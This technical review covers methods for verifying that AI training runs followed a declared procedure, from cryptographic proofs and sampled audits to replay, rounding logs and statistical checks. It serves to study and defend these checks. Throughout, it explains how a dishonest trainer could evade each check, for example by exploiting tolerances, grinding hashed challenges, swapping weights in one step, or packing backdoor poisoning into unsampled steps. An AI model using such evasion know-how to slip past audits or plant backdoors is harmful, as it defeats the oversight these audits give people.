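An exact proof also requires the GPU to add numbers in a known order, because the trainer must reproduce the committed values when the auditor asks for a proof. The design fixes this order by using a deterministic version of each kernel (a small GPU program that carries out one operation). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on eight H100 GPUs.

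| Text length | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Almost all of the slowdown in deterministic mode comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes 23% to 82% longer, depending on the length of the text. Matrix products add about 0.8%, and communication between the GPUs adds practically nothing.

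The overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% applies only to the fairly simple setup in this test, in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and processes its own data. The largest models also use tensor parallelism, which splits a single matrix product across several GPUs. The GPUs must then add up their partial results in every layer, and on the fast links inside one server, the order of addition is not fixed for messages above 128 MB. The deterministic settings lose 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. The paper estimates that even the setting with the smaller loss could add 6% to 10% to the time for a step, but elsewhere expects the effect to be small because the GPUs can compute while they communicate. It proposes a custom kernel that always adds in the same order, but nobody has yet built and tested it.

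Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, round differently and handle very small numbers differently, so for now each type needs a hand-written circuit. If the trainer and auditor use different types of GPU, getting exactly the same results requires other methods, such as recording the trainer's rounding decisions for the auditor to copy.

Hardware faults are a further problem, because GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, roughly once per 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so it would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. Even an honest trainer couldn't produce an exact proof for the affected operations, and a trainer who deliberately changed the computation could blame a hardware fault.

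### Checking each layer within a tolerance

Proving that each layer's output is correct to within, say, 0.001 can completely fail to show that the network's final output is close to correct, even if the network behaves normally in every test (Zamir, 2026, *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*). An auditor might accept such a proof because floating-point results are approximate anyway.

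The attack adds a few extra values to each layer. Each layer between the first and the last doubles them, and the last layer adds them to the output. In an honest computation they start at zero and stay there, so the network gives the same answers as before. A cheating prover sets one of them to 0.001 in the first layer, which is within the tolerance, and computes everything else correctly. In a network with 20 layers, the error doubles 18 times and reaches 262. With a final weight of 0.15, which would not look suspicious, it moves the output by about 40, enough to turn any answer between −20 and 20 into any other in that range.

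Zamir's result concerns inference. Training gives a cheating trainer many more opportunities, because the tolerated errors enter the weights at every step and later training can magnify them. A proof system that tolerates errors must therefore control both the size of each error and its growth.

### Approximate sumcheck

Bitan and colleagues (EUROCRYPT 2026) do this for sumcheck. The trainer and the auditor both compute with real or complex numbers and round as they go. The protocol has two error thresholds, δ and Δ. An honest claim must be within δ of the true sum, and the auditor's checks are loose enough that it always passes. A claim that is off by more than Δ must fail with high probability. Suppose the true sum is 100, δ is 0.001 and Δ is 1. A claim of 100.0005 always passes, a claim of 102 almost always fails, and a claim of 100.3 could go either way.

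The two thresholds have to be far apart because a cheating trainer can reduce an error gradually. In the earlier sumcheck example, the true total was 100 and the honest trainer sent g(t) = 2t² + 18t + 40. A trainer who claims 106 can send

p(t) = g(t) + 6t² = 8t² + 18t + 40

The trainer's polynomial passes the first check, since p(0) + p(1) = 40 + 66 = 106. The auditor then picks a random t, which in this version lies between 0 and 1. If t is 0.5, the trainer's polynomial gives 51 and the correct one gives 49.5. The error the trainer has to defend has shrunk from 6 to 1.5.

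In a finite field, this would gain the trainer nothing, because a value close to the correct one is still wrong. When the auditor accepts values within a tolerance, the trainer can repeat the trick in each round until the error is small enough to pass. The protocol halves the tolerance every round, but the error shrinks faster. After ten rounds, the error of 6 has fallen below a ten-millionth more than half the time.

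Bitan and colleagues limit this attack with a type of theorem that goes back to 1936. A polynomial of low degree that is large somewhere can be close to zero on only a small part of its range, so a random t rarely shrinks the error by much. The limit is tighter if the auditor picks points on the unit circle in the complex numbers. For v rounds, polynomials of degree d and |S| possible challenges, the soundness error is then roughly

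v·d/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)·δ/Δ)^(1/c), with c close to 2d

The first term is the same as in ordinary sumcheck, and the second comes from the gradual attack. The second term stays small only if the ratio of Δ to δ grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The paper analyzes the inner product of two vectors with about a billion entries, which takes 30 rounds. Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times as large as δ for a false claim to fail half the time, and 2²²⁷ times as large for a soundness error of 2⁻³⁰. If the claim were a GPU's own 32-bit result, with δ at 10⁻⁷, even the smaller ratio would put Δ around 10²⁶, and the proof would rule out almost nothing. The trainer therefore has to recompute the sum with at least two extra 64-bit words of precision, which software can build from ordinary floating-point instructions. The proof then applies to this more precise sum. The auditor still has to set a tolerance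 at each layer for how far the GPU's result may differ from it, and Zamir's attack exploits tolerances of this kind.

These figures also depend on the auditor picking each challenge live. If the trainer derives the challenges by hashing, as in a proof that anyone can check later, the trainer can try many versions of a message in every round and keep the one with the most favourable t. Bitan and colleagues show that this attack comes close to the limit they prove. By their formula, the same inner product would need about 7,700 extra bits to reach the usual 128-bit security. Running many copies of the protocol in parallel might reduce the number of extra bits, but that depends on a conjecture.

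The protocol is only one component of a full proof system, which would also need polynomial commitments that remain secure when values are approximate. Bitan and colleagues leave those commitments for later work and haven't measured a prover's speed.

### From a single sum to a whole circuit

Das and colleagues have since extended the method to GKR. GKR normally merges two claims about a layer by drawing a line through the points where the claims are made, but that line leaves the unit circle, where the limits on cheating hold. The new protocol labels the gates with evenly spaced points on the circle and merges two claimed values, such as 6 and 11, into 6 + 11λ, where λ is a random point on the circle. The trainer must state both values before learning λ, so any errors in them are unlikely to cancel.

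An error can still shrink at every reduction from the output down to the inputs. The protocol therefore sets its error thresholds backwards, starting at the inputs, which the auditor checks directly. The last threshold is the smallest error that this check is sure to catch. Each earlier threshold is large enough that an error of that size should still reach the next threshold after the reduction, allowing for the auditor's own rounding. A trainer can shrink the error in each round, but has only a small chance of getting it below the next threshold. Suppose that each of three reductions shrinks an error by at most a factor of 1,000, except with a small probability. To catch an output error of 1, the final check has to detect an error of 10⁻⁹, and both parties have to compute at least that precisely throughout.

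The smallest allowed factor depends on how much risk the auditor accepts. For polynomials of degree D on a circle with N possible challenges, Das and colleagues prove that a random point shrinks an error to a fraction α of its maximum with probability at most D·(α^(1/D) + 1/N). For a quadratic and a large N, the chance of a millionfold reduction is at most about 1 in 500. In practice, α has to be much smaller than one millionth because a circuit has many rounds.

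Each layer uses up some of the precision, so the number of bits needed grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, up to a logarithmic factor. The prover needs only about S·log S operations for a circuit with S gates, but each operation works on these long numbers. Even at ten bits per layer, the 15,625 layers of the unrolled one-weight run would need numbers more than 150,000 bits long.

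Proving a whole run this way also has a more basic problem. The guarantee compares the claimed output with the result of exact arithmetic, and experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that an honest GPU run from scratch won't end anywhere near that result. The trainer would instead have to prove single steps or short stretches, committing to the state between them. The auditor would then know that each stretch was nearly right, but a cheating trainer could still choose the small errors in each.

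The protocol by Das and colleagues exists only in theory. It covers only circuits of additions and multiplications, so ReLU, softmax and Adam's square roots would need polynomial approximations or separate proofs. The zero-knowledge version also requires communication that grows almost in proportion to the private input, which for training includes the dataset, so the proof would be at least as hard to transmit as the dataset.

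## How much does it show to prove only a random sample of steps?

Most of the systems described so far prove every training step. At Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years, while proving 459 of them would take less than five days. If the auditor picks those 459 steps at random and every proof is valid, that is strong evidence that at least about 99% of the steps were correct. The trainer could still have falsified a few steps, and some of the most harmful kinds of cheating require falsifying only one step.

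### Why the trainer must commit before the draw

A sampled proof covers randomly chosen steps from a run whose states the trainer has already committed to. The protocol has five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and the algorithm. The auditor picks a secret random seed and commits to it, so that the auditor can't choose particular steps after seeing the record.
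2. After every training step, the trainer publishes a commitment to the new weights and optimizer state. Each entry in this record also contains a hash of the previous entry, so changing an early entry means changing all the later ones.
3. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry, which freezes the record.
4. The auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps to prove.
5. For each of these steps, the trainer proves that the declared algorithm, applied to the committed state before the step and the right batch of committed data, gives the committed state after it.

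The protocol fails if the auditor draws the sample before the trainer's record is fixed. A trainer who knows the sample before training can follow the algorithm in those steps and cheat in all the others. If theirregularities come first but the record can still be edited after the draw, the trainer can repair the sampled steps. Suppose the auditor draws step 500, where the trainer cheated. The trainer reruns that step honestly from the recorded state 499 and replaces the recorded state 500 with the result. The recorded state 501 no longer follows from state 500, but the auditor won't notice because step 501 isn't in the sample.

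The trainer must not generate the randomness either. Deriving it by hashing the commitments, as most non-interactive proofs do, is safe only when a false proof has practically no chance of passing. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 100 steps misses all of them more than a third of the time. The trainer could keep changing an irrelevant random string in the last commitment and hashing again until the sample contains no false steps, which would take about three attempts. Even with 10% of the steps false, it would take about 38,000 attempts on average, which a computer can make in less than a second. The randomness therefore has to come from the auditor or from a public source that nobody can predict.

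The trainer also has to keep, or be able to recompute, everything needed to prove any step in the record. If the trainer can't produce the data for a sampled step, the auditor has to reject the run instead of sampling another step. Otherwise a trainer could claim to have lost the data for every false step.

The same order works when the auditor re-runs the sampled steps instead of checking proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses random sampling from pre-committed records in both cases. Its tentative "plan A" is to evaluate the evidence in environments cut off from any network, and its "plan B" is to use zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

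### The chance of missing every false step

Call a step false if the committed state after it is not what the algorithm produces from the committed state before it. If a share s of the steps is false, one random draw hits an honest step with probability 1 − s. The probability that k draws all hit honest steps is

(1 − s)ᵏ

Because the auditor never draws the same step twice, the true probability is slightly lower, but the difference is negligible for a small sample. The table gives the chance that a sample from 100,000 steps misses every false step.

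| Steps in the sample | 10% false (10,000 steps) | 1% false (1,000 steps) | 0.1% false (100 steps) | One false step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 459 | practically 0 | 1% | 63% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |

To have a 99% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1% of the steps, the auditor must check k steps, where (1 − 0.01)ᵏ is at most 0.01. That means k must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) = 458.2, or 459 steps. For a smaller falsified share s, k is roughly 4.6/s, or about 4,600 steps for a share of 0.1%. To catch a single false step with the same confidence, the auditor would have to check 99,000 of the 100,000 steps.

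The sample size needed to detect a given share of false steps doesn't depend on the length of the run. The auditor needs 459 proofs whether the run has 100,000 steps or 10 million. But 1% is 1,000 steps in the shorter run and 100,000 in the longer one, so the number of false steps that could go undetected grows with the run.

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed that the trainer save checkpoints during training, put them into a signed hash tree, and let the auditor repeat randomly chosen transitions between them. In one example, the trainer falsifies five of 2,500 transitions and the auditor checks 50. The trainer escapes detection about 90% of the time.

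A valid sampled proof therefore supports the claim that nearly all the steps were honest. Stronger cryptography would barely strengthen that claim, because the chance that the sample misses every falsified step is far larger than the chance of forging a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their version "detection-grade" for this reason. With 1,000 sampled steps, it fails to catch a trainer who falsified 1% of all steps about once in 23,000 audits.

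### Cheating that needs only a few steps

Skipping steps saves money in proportion to the number skipped, so a trainer who skips 1% of them saves about 1% of the training cost. Checking 100 randomly sampled steps exposes this 63% of the time. If exposure also cancels the saving, a fine of 0.6% of the training cost is enough to make skipping unprofitable on average. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits in this way so that the auditor needs to re-run only small parts of a run. A single false step is much harder to deter, because checking 100 samples catches it only one time in a thousand. The fine would then have to be more than 999 times what the trainer gains.

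Sampling also works well for detecting large amounts of undeclared data. If a trainer uses α times as much data as the committed dataset contains, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps uses records outside the dataset. The probability that k samples all miss these steps is α⁻ᵏ. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that two samples are enough to detect, with 99% probability, a trainer using ten times the committed amount. At the same probability, detecting twice the committed amount takes seven samples, and detecting 10% more than that amount takes 49.

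Poisoning is harder to catch. A trainer might use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite research finding that it takes a near-constant number of poisoned samples to poison a language model. If so, the attacker doesn't have to falsify more steps in a longer run, and the false steps make up a smaller share of it. In their own tests, Liu and Sharma re-ran 1% of the steps and caught practically every poisoning attack large enough to matter, but they spread the attacks evenly over the run. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, an auditor has a 99% chance of catching an attack spread over 459 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one packed into a single step.

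A false step can also contain far more than one step's worth of training. Berghoff points out that a trainer can understate the number of steps between two checkpoints and run many more on a large amount of poisoned data, while the record shows an ordinary transition. Committing to a state after every step doesn't prevent this, because nobody knows what the trainer did between two committed states unless that step is in the sample.

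In the extreme case, the trainer follows the declared algorithm for 99,999 of 100,000 steps and uses the other step to replace the weights with those of a different model. A random sample of 100 steps misses the swap 99.9% of the time. Always checking the last step doesn't help much, since the trainer can swap the weights one step earlier and run the last step honestly.

Berghoff considers sampling a step more often if the weights change unusually much in it, but notes that the trainer can spread the change over neighbouring steps. If the change is spread over ten steps, a uniform sample of 100 still misses all of them about 99% of the time. In a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't see the weights, so to sample this way, the trainer would have to prove the size of the change for every step in the run.

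### A sampled proof for a frontier model

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which nobody has built in full, applies sampling to the largest training runs. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a "dense" language model, meaning that every token passes through all of its layers' weights.

The trainer first writes a training specification, a structured description of one complete step. It includes the layers and their sizes, the number format, the order of additions, how the GPUs exchange data, the optimizer, and the seed for shuffling the data. The trainer then publishes a single hash that commits to the specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification stays private, which a proof of training doesn't normally allow. The public checking program works for any model and reads the specification as a private input, so the auditor learns only the number of layers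 and the approximate scale.

Next, the auditor picks random records from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves one complete training step on them from the initial weights. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to a computation that the trainer's GPUs can perform. The trainer can't prepare the proof in advance because the auditor picks the records only after the trainer publishes the hash.

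At every training step, the GPUs compute six Merkle roots per layer, which commit to the layer's input, its output, its attention output, and its query, key and value matrices. A model with 126 layers has 756 roots per step, which take up about 24 kB and commit to about 35 GB of intermediate results. The roots go into the hash chain that the auditor later freezes.

So far every commitment comes from the trainer, who could publish a consistent record of a run that never took place on those machines. The design therefore adds a device (a "tap") that the auditor installs on the cables between the servers. The tap hashes all the traffic, and any sampled value that crossed the network must match both the tap's record and the trainer's. A weaker version that is easier to deploy uses programmable network cards with signed software. Neither version can record traffic between GPUs inside the same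 server.

The tap also lets the auditor count messages. GPUs in different servers exchange data at every step, so a trainer who secretly runs extra steps on the same cluster produces more messages than the record accounts for. This makes Berghoff's attack harder, but a trainer could still prepare poisoned weights on other machines and load them between two steps. The message count would be normal, and the auditor compares the messages' contents with the trainer's record only for sampled steps.

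### Checking the sample in a virtual machine

The trainer proves the sampled operations with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a proof system for ordinary programs. A developer compiles the program for a simple simulated processor, and the zkVM proves that this processor executed the instructions correctly, so nobody has to write a new circuit for each program.

Simulating floating-point arithmetic this way is slow, because a single multiplication and addition would take about 1,000 processor cycles. The design therefore adds eight purpose-built circuits that the program can call for frequent operations, including the floating-point circuit for multiplication and addition described earlier.

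The trainer loads the stored weights, re-runs the training step on ordinary GPUs outside the zkVM, and gives the results to the checking program inside it. To check one entry of a matrix product, the program needs that entry, the matching row of the input, and the matching column of the weights. It uses Merkle paths to verify that they belong to the committed matrices, then computes the dot product of the row and column and compares it with the entry. It also checks that each layer's output has the same Merkle root as the next layer's input, and that the new weights follow from the old weights and the gradients.

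Even so, recomputing every entry would take years for a single step, so the auditor also samples inside the step. It draws 4,605 entries from each matrix product, and the same formula applies with entries in place of steps. If the trainer changed 1% of the entries, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But the auditor has only about a 0.5% chance of catching a trainer who changed one entry in a million.

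Even one entry in a million can include many weights. The largest weight matrix in each layer's attention has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, so one millionth of its entries is about 268 weights. The trainer can also compute everything that follows from the changed entries correctly, so they remain the only false entries in the record even if their effects spread through the whole model.

The trainer is much more likely to be caught if they repeat this small change. If they make it at every step and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the auditor draws 4.6 million entries from that matrix product in total and catches the change 99% of the time. If they make it at only one of 100,000 steps, an auditor who samples 100 steps catches it about once in 200,000 audits.

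For attention, the auditor samples only 500 entries, because the GPU program never stores its intermediate results and checking one entry means recomputing the attention for a whole row of scores. If 1% of the entries are changed, the auditor misses the change 0.7% of the time.

### Estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' results repeatable, which slows training by 1.6% to 8.2%. They measured that slowdown only on a much smaller model. They expect hashing to add 0.5% to 1.5%, although it added 1.6% to 3.3% in their test program.

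They put storage at less than 0.1%, assuming that the trainer keeps the weights from only the last 100 steps (81 TB). If the auditor waited until the end of a 100,000-step run to draw the sample, it could include any step, so the trainer would have to store 81,000 TB or recompute old states from checkpoints. The alternative is to divide the run into short windows. The auditor freezes each window and samples steps from it, and the trainer proves those steps before deleting the data. The researchers note that this version needs its own security analysis.

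The proofs add to the cost. The table shows the estimated costs on 1,024 GPUs, along with the number of proofs in the researchers' example of a realistic audit.

| What the trainer proves | Time | Cost per proof | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 min | $360 | 100 |
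| All 126 layers, forward and backward | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 |

The example audit costs about $326,000, or 0.3% of the training budget. Only ten of its proofs cover all the layers. If 1% of the steps are false, ten random steps miss all of them 90% of the time. The 10,000 small proofs make up for this if everything in a false step is wrong, but they help much less if the trainer falsifies only one matrix product per false step. A step contains about 2,600 matrix products, so checking one random product from a random step has about a 1 in 265,000 chance of hitting a false one. All 10,000 checks together would find one less than 4% of the time.

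An auditor who wants the 99% chance of drawing a false step would need 459 of the largest proofs, which would cost about $6.4 million and could more than double the overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of 500 to 1,000 such proofs at $7 million to $14 million, but argue that some narrower claims need far fewer.

Even the largest proofs cover less than a real training step. The estimate is for 2,048 tokens, while a step at this scale processes millions of tokens across thousands of GPUs. The auditor would have to either require much more proving for each step or sample parts of the step as well, which gives the trainer another place to hide a change. The researchers also say the proving speed they assume may be optimistic for floating-point circuits.

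### Unsolved parts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. They list 13 open problems. Two of them came up earlier: proving the backward pass of a full language model in floating point, and making attention repeatable without slowing it down. Of the rest, these matter most for whether the design can work:

- **Matching network traffic to the record.** The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format, and much of what it sends consists of partial sums. The auditor needs a reliable way to tell which bytes belong to which committed value.
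- **Traffic inside a server.** The tap can't see it, and current GPUs offer no fast enough way to record it.
- **Other kinds of training.** Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which decide during the computation which weights each token uses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data. The basic design covers neither, nor training spread over several data centres.

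The paper also claims more broadly that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is wrong, because zkDL and Kaizen both prove the backward pass for networks with about 10 million parameters, and the paper itself mentions zkDL's work at that scale. But both systems use fixed-point numbers and neither proves a language model, so the narrower claim about full language models in floating point is correct.

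Hardware faults are another open problem because they can make an honest trainer fail a sampled audit. A run of this size is expected to have 100 to 1,000 silent GPU errors. If they all fall in different steps out of 100,000, a sample of 459 steps has a 37% to 99% chance of including at least one faulty step. When the trainer re-runs that step without the error, the results generally won't match the committed roots, and the audit fails.

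One of the three researchers has since applied for funding to work on affordable protocols of this kind. In the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the researcher says the most likely reason for failure is that the secure protocols would be too expensive and the affordable ones would be open to attack.

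## Can an auditor re-run steps instead of asking for a proof?

An auditor who has the training program, the state before a step and the batch for that step can run the step again and compare the result with the state the trainer committed to. This method, called replay, needs no circuit. It runs on ordinary GPUs at normal speed, so checking a step takes about as much computation as the original step did. Re-running 459 of 100,000 steps takes about 0.5% of the whole run's computation.

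However, the auditor normally sees the weights and the data, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide. Hardware noise is the other difficulty, because two GPUs can run the same step correctly and end with slightly different weights. The auditor therefore needs either a way to make both computations agree exactly or a rule for how much difference to accept.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the best-known early scheme, proof-of-learning, in 2021, mainly so that a model's owner could show that they had trained it. The trainer saves the model's state at intervals and records which data was used between saves. A verifier later re-runs some intervals and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the next saved state. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the verifier picks the intervals in which the weights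 changed most, because a forged record seemed likely to contain suspiciously large changes.

A forger can exploit both parts of this check by predicting which intervals the verifier will choose and by hiding false results within the tolerance meant for hardware noise. Later researchers forged records that passed the check with less computation than honest training needs. Others argued that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without first solving open problems in the theory of deep learning.

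Zhao and colleagues tried to make forgery unprofitable rather than catch every instance. Their scheme requires the trainer to use assigned random seeds, the verifier re-runs randomly chosen stages, and a trainer who fails the check loses money. For a run of E epochs, the verifier does on the order of log(E)/E of the training work. They expect high-precision arithmetic and a very small tolerance to account for the remaining differences between machines. Such penalties deter a trainer who wants to save computation, but may not deter one who would pay to plant a backdoor.

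### Finding the first step that differs

In optimistic verification, everybody accepts the trainer's result unless somebody challenges it. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed a procedure for such challenges on blockchains in 2019, and Srivastava, Arora and Boneh adapted it to training in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

Suppose a run has eight steps. The trainer hashes the state after each step and puts the hashes into a Merkle tree. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds a second tree. If the two roots are equal, all eight states agree and the audit is over. If the roots differ, the two parties compare hashes further down:

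1. The hash over steps 1 to 4 matches, so the first difference lies in steps 5 to 8.
2. The hash over steps 5 and 6 differs.
3. The hash for step 5 alone matches, so the parties disagree about the result of step 6.

A judge then takes the state after step 5, which both parties accept, re-runs step 6 and checks whose hash matches the result. Each earlier comparison of hashes halves the range of disputed steps, so 17 comparisons are enough for 100,000 steps. A trainer who doesn't reveal a hash in time fails the audit. If the trainer hashes only every hundredth state, the judge has to re-run a hundred steps.

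This procedure can catch a single false step anywhere in the run, even one in which the trainer swaps in a different model, because the auditor repeats every step. A sampled audit would almost certainly miss a single false step. But the auditor needs as much computing power as the trainer, and the binary search saves work only for the judge. The client can appoint several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to catch a trainer who cheats.

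Auditors still need a reason to check. If trainers almost never cheat, an auditor who repeats every run uses a lot of compute and finds nothing, and may start approving runs without checking them. Zhao and colleagues add a "capture-the-flag" protocol to keep auditors checking even when nobody cheats.

### Copying the trainer's rounding decisions

The binary search works only if two honest runs produce identical hashes, and changing one bit of one weight changes the hash completely. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh get exact agreement between different types of GPU by computing in 64-bit floating point and rounding the output of every layer to 32 bits. Different GPUs may add numbers in different orders, but this affects only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding nearly always removes the difference.

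Rounding fails to make the two results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The trainer therefore logs the direction of each rounding, and the auditor follows the log. In this example the trainer logged "down", so the auditor rounds 2.5001 down to 2.

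Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, the trainer rounds down to 2 and the auditor rounds up to 2. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1 instead. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when a value is very close to its rounded result.

With this method, training runs on three types of Nvidia GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced exactly the same weights. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They also had to generate random numbers in smaller blocks, because some GPUs gave different results from the same seed once a program asked for more than 40,960 numbers at a time.

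The auditor needed very few of the logged decisions. For ResNet-50, the trainer logged about 456 million per step and the auditor corrected about 25. Rounding more coarsely, by also clearing the last five or six bits of each 32-bit number, removed the need for corrections in these tests. But the trainer can't know in advance which decisions the auditor will need, so the log has to include them all.

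After compression, the log takes 96 MB per step for ResNet-50, about as much as the weights. The full run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10 would produce about 7.5 TB. For GPT-2, the log takes about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB to save the full training state, as in proof-of-learning. But the log grows with the amount of text, and those steps contained only 512 tokens each. With half a million tokens per step, it would take roughly 20 GB per step.

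Rounding and logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The paper also lists the slower high-precision arithmetic as a limitation and leaves training across many GPUs to later work.

Even so, replay was far faster than a cryptographic proof. On the VGG-11 task for which Kaizen's preprint reports 22 minutes per step, training and auditing took 6 seconds. However, the logs for 3,125 steps would total 3.75 GB, and the auditor sees the weights and data, which Kaizen hides.

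A dishonest trainer could also try to steer the model through the log. The paper argues that the trainer could change little this way, because the auditor copies a decision from the log only when its own value is near a boundary. Runs on two GPU types also differed less than a hundredth as much as runs with the data in a different order. But the published correction rule doesn't test how near the boundary the auditor's value is, so an auditor would have to add that test.

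### Accepting small differences

Other systems allow small differences in the results and re-run only part of the training. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) is designed for scientists who want to verify each other's training runs. The trainer first publishes a "blueprint" with the data, the model and the procedure, then commits to the state at the start and end of each 50-step segment of the run. The verifier re-runs ten random segments and measures how far each result is from the committed end state, as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

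To test this, the researchers faked runs by training for only part of the time and committing the last genuine state for every remaining step. The table shows how many of these runs passed the spot-check, with 45 runs for each share and type of network.

| Share of the run faked | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured, over three types of network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
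| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 faked runs passed. In 21 of them, all ten randomly sampled segments were genuine. In the other, one sampled segment was partly faked, but its error of 0.58 was within the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The verifier would need to sample 29 segments instead of ten to catch 95% of runs that are 10% faked.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error that the verifier finds when re-running parts of its own training. For the image classifier, whose GPU operations weren't exactly repeatable, the tolerance reached 0.84, so a committed end state could miss the correct one by 84% of the distance travelled and still pass. The spot-check still rejected every run in which the trainer flipped the signs of some gradients or poisoned the labels, because those attacks affected every segment.

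SciCheck also has a statistical test that doesn't require saved states. It compares summary statistics of the trainer's gradients with those from the verifier's own run. One statistic is the square of the average gradient entry, divided by the average of the squared entries. Flipping the signs of 10% of the entries shrinks the average to about 80% of its original value and this ratio to about 64%, so strong tampering is easy to detect. But the test can't detect a faked record into which the trainer has copied genuine statistics, and none of the statistical detectors in the study did much better than chance on these records.

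The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the verifier also had to do a training run, so the total took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. The networks had at most 500,000 weights, and the researchers haven't implemented the public ledger that would hold the commitments. The design also doesn't check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, or that the last segment ends at the submitted model, so a trainer could commit to an honest run and hand over a different model. Comparing the committed hashes would fix this.

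OVIG, by Su and colleagues, does require the intervals to join up. Neighbouring intervals share a committed state, and the sequence must begin at the declared model and end at the delivered one. A committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals. It then computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the trainer's claimed weights and once with the weights from the re-run, and compares the two.

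OVIG's test is also stricter than a single limit on the total difference, because a total over 25 million gradient entries can look normal even if a few entries are badly wrong. OVIG sorts the differences from smallest to largest and sets a separate limit at many points along the list. It derives these limits from honest replays on ten types of GPU, then multiplies them by a safety factor of three. Even without the safety factor, the check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests.

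Su and colleagues tested the limits against a trainer who knows them and adds a second gradient, as strong as the check allows, to push chosen predictions towards wrong answers. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the attack changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions when nobody checked and none under OVIG's limits, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. With a check on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, it changed none at intervals of one step, 31 at 400 steps and all 100 at 2,000. Longer intervals need a looser distance limit, which lets the attacker move the weights further.

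Long intervals also reduce OVIG's computation and storage overhead. For a run of a million steps that trains 25 million of the model's weights, re-running 5% of the intervals with a committee of five adds 14.3% to the computation if each interval has 2,000 steps. Checking the same share one step at a time would bring total computation to more than 16 times that of training alone, because the committee would have to load and authenticate many more separate states. The longer intervals also cut storage from about 91 TiB to 46 GiB. Su and colleagues calculate that rounding logs would need more than a thousand times as much storage in the same setting.

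The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. If it opens 5% of them, a trainer who cheats in one interval escapes 95% of the time, so OVIG relies on the trainer's deposit to make cheating unprofitable. The audit also requires most committee members, and whoever calibrates the limits, to be honest. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state or keep the data private.

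### Checking inside the trainer's own machine

Replay doesn't have to expose the training data if the check runs on the trainer's own computer. The auditor then has to be sure the trainer can't tamper with the checking program.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) takes this approach. After every step, a checking program records separate hashes of the data, the optimizer state and a "sketch" of the weights. It uses a secret key to determine whether to replay the step only after recording these hashes, and it replays about 1% of steps. The replay uses the same GPUs and compiled code as the training, so an honest step should match exactly.

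The program computes the sketch, a quick summary of the weights, by multiplying each weight matrix by a thin, fixed matrix. For a row of three weights, the sketch might be the single number (w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃)/3. Changing only one weight always changes this number, so a trainer who wants to hide a change has to alter at least two, for instance by adding 2 to w₁ and subtracting 1 from w₂. If the sketch has l numbers per row, a hidden change has to affect at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. Anyone with the finished model can compute its sketch and look for the matching entry in the certificate.

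For a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training with these records and replays took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without them. These were full pre-training steps, whereas circuit proofs for models with billions of weights cover only LoRA fine-tuning.

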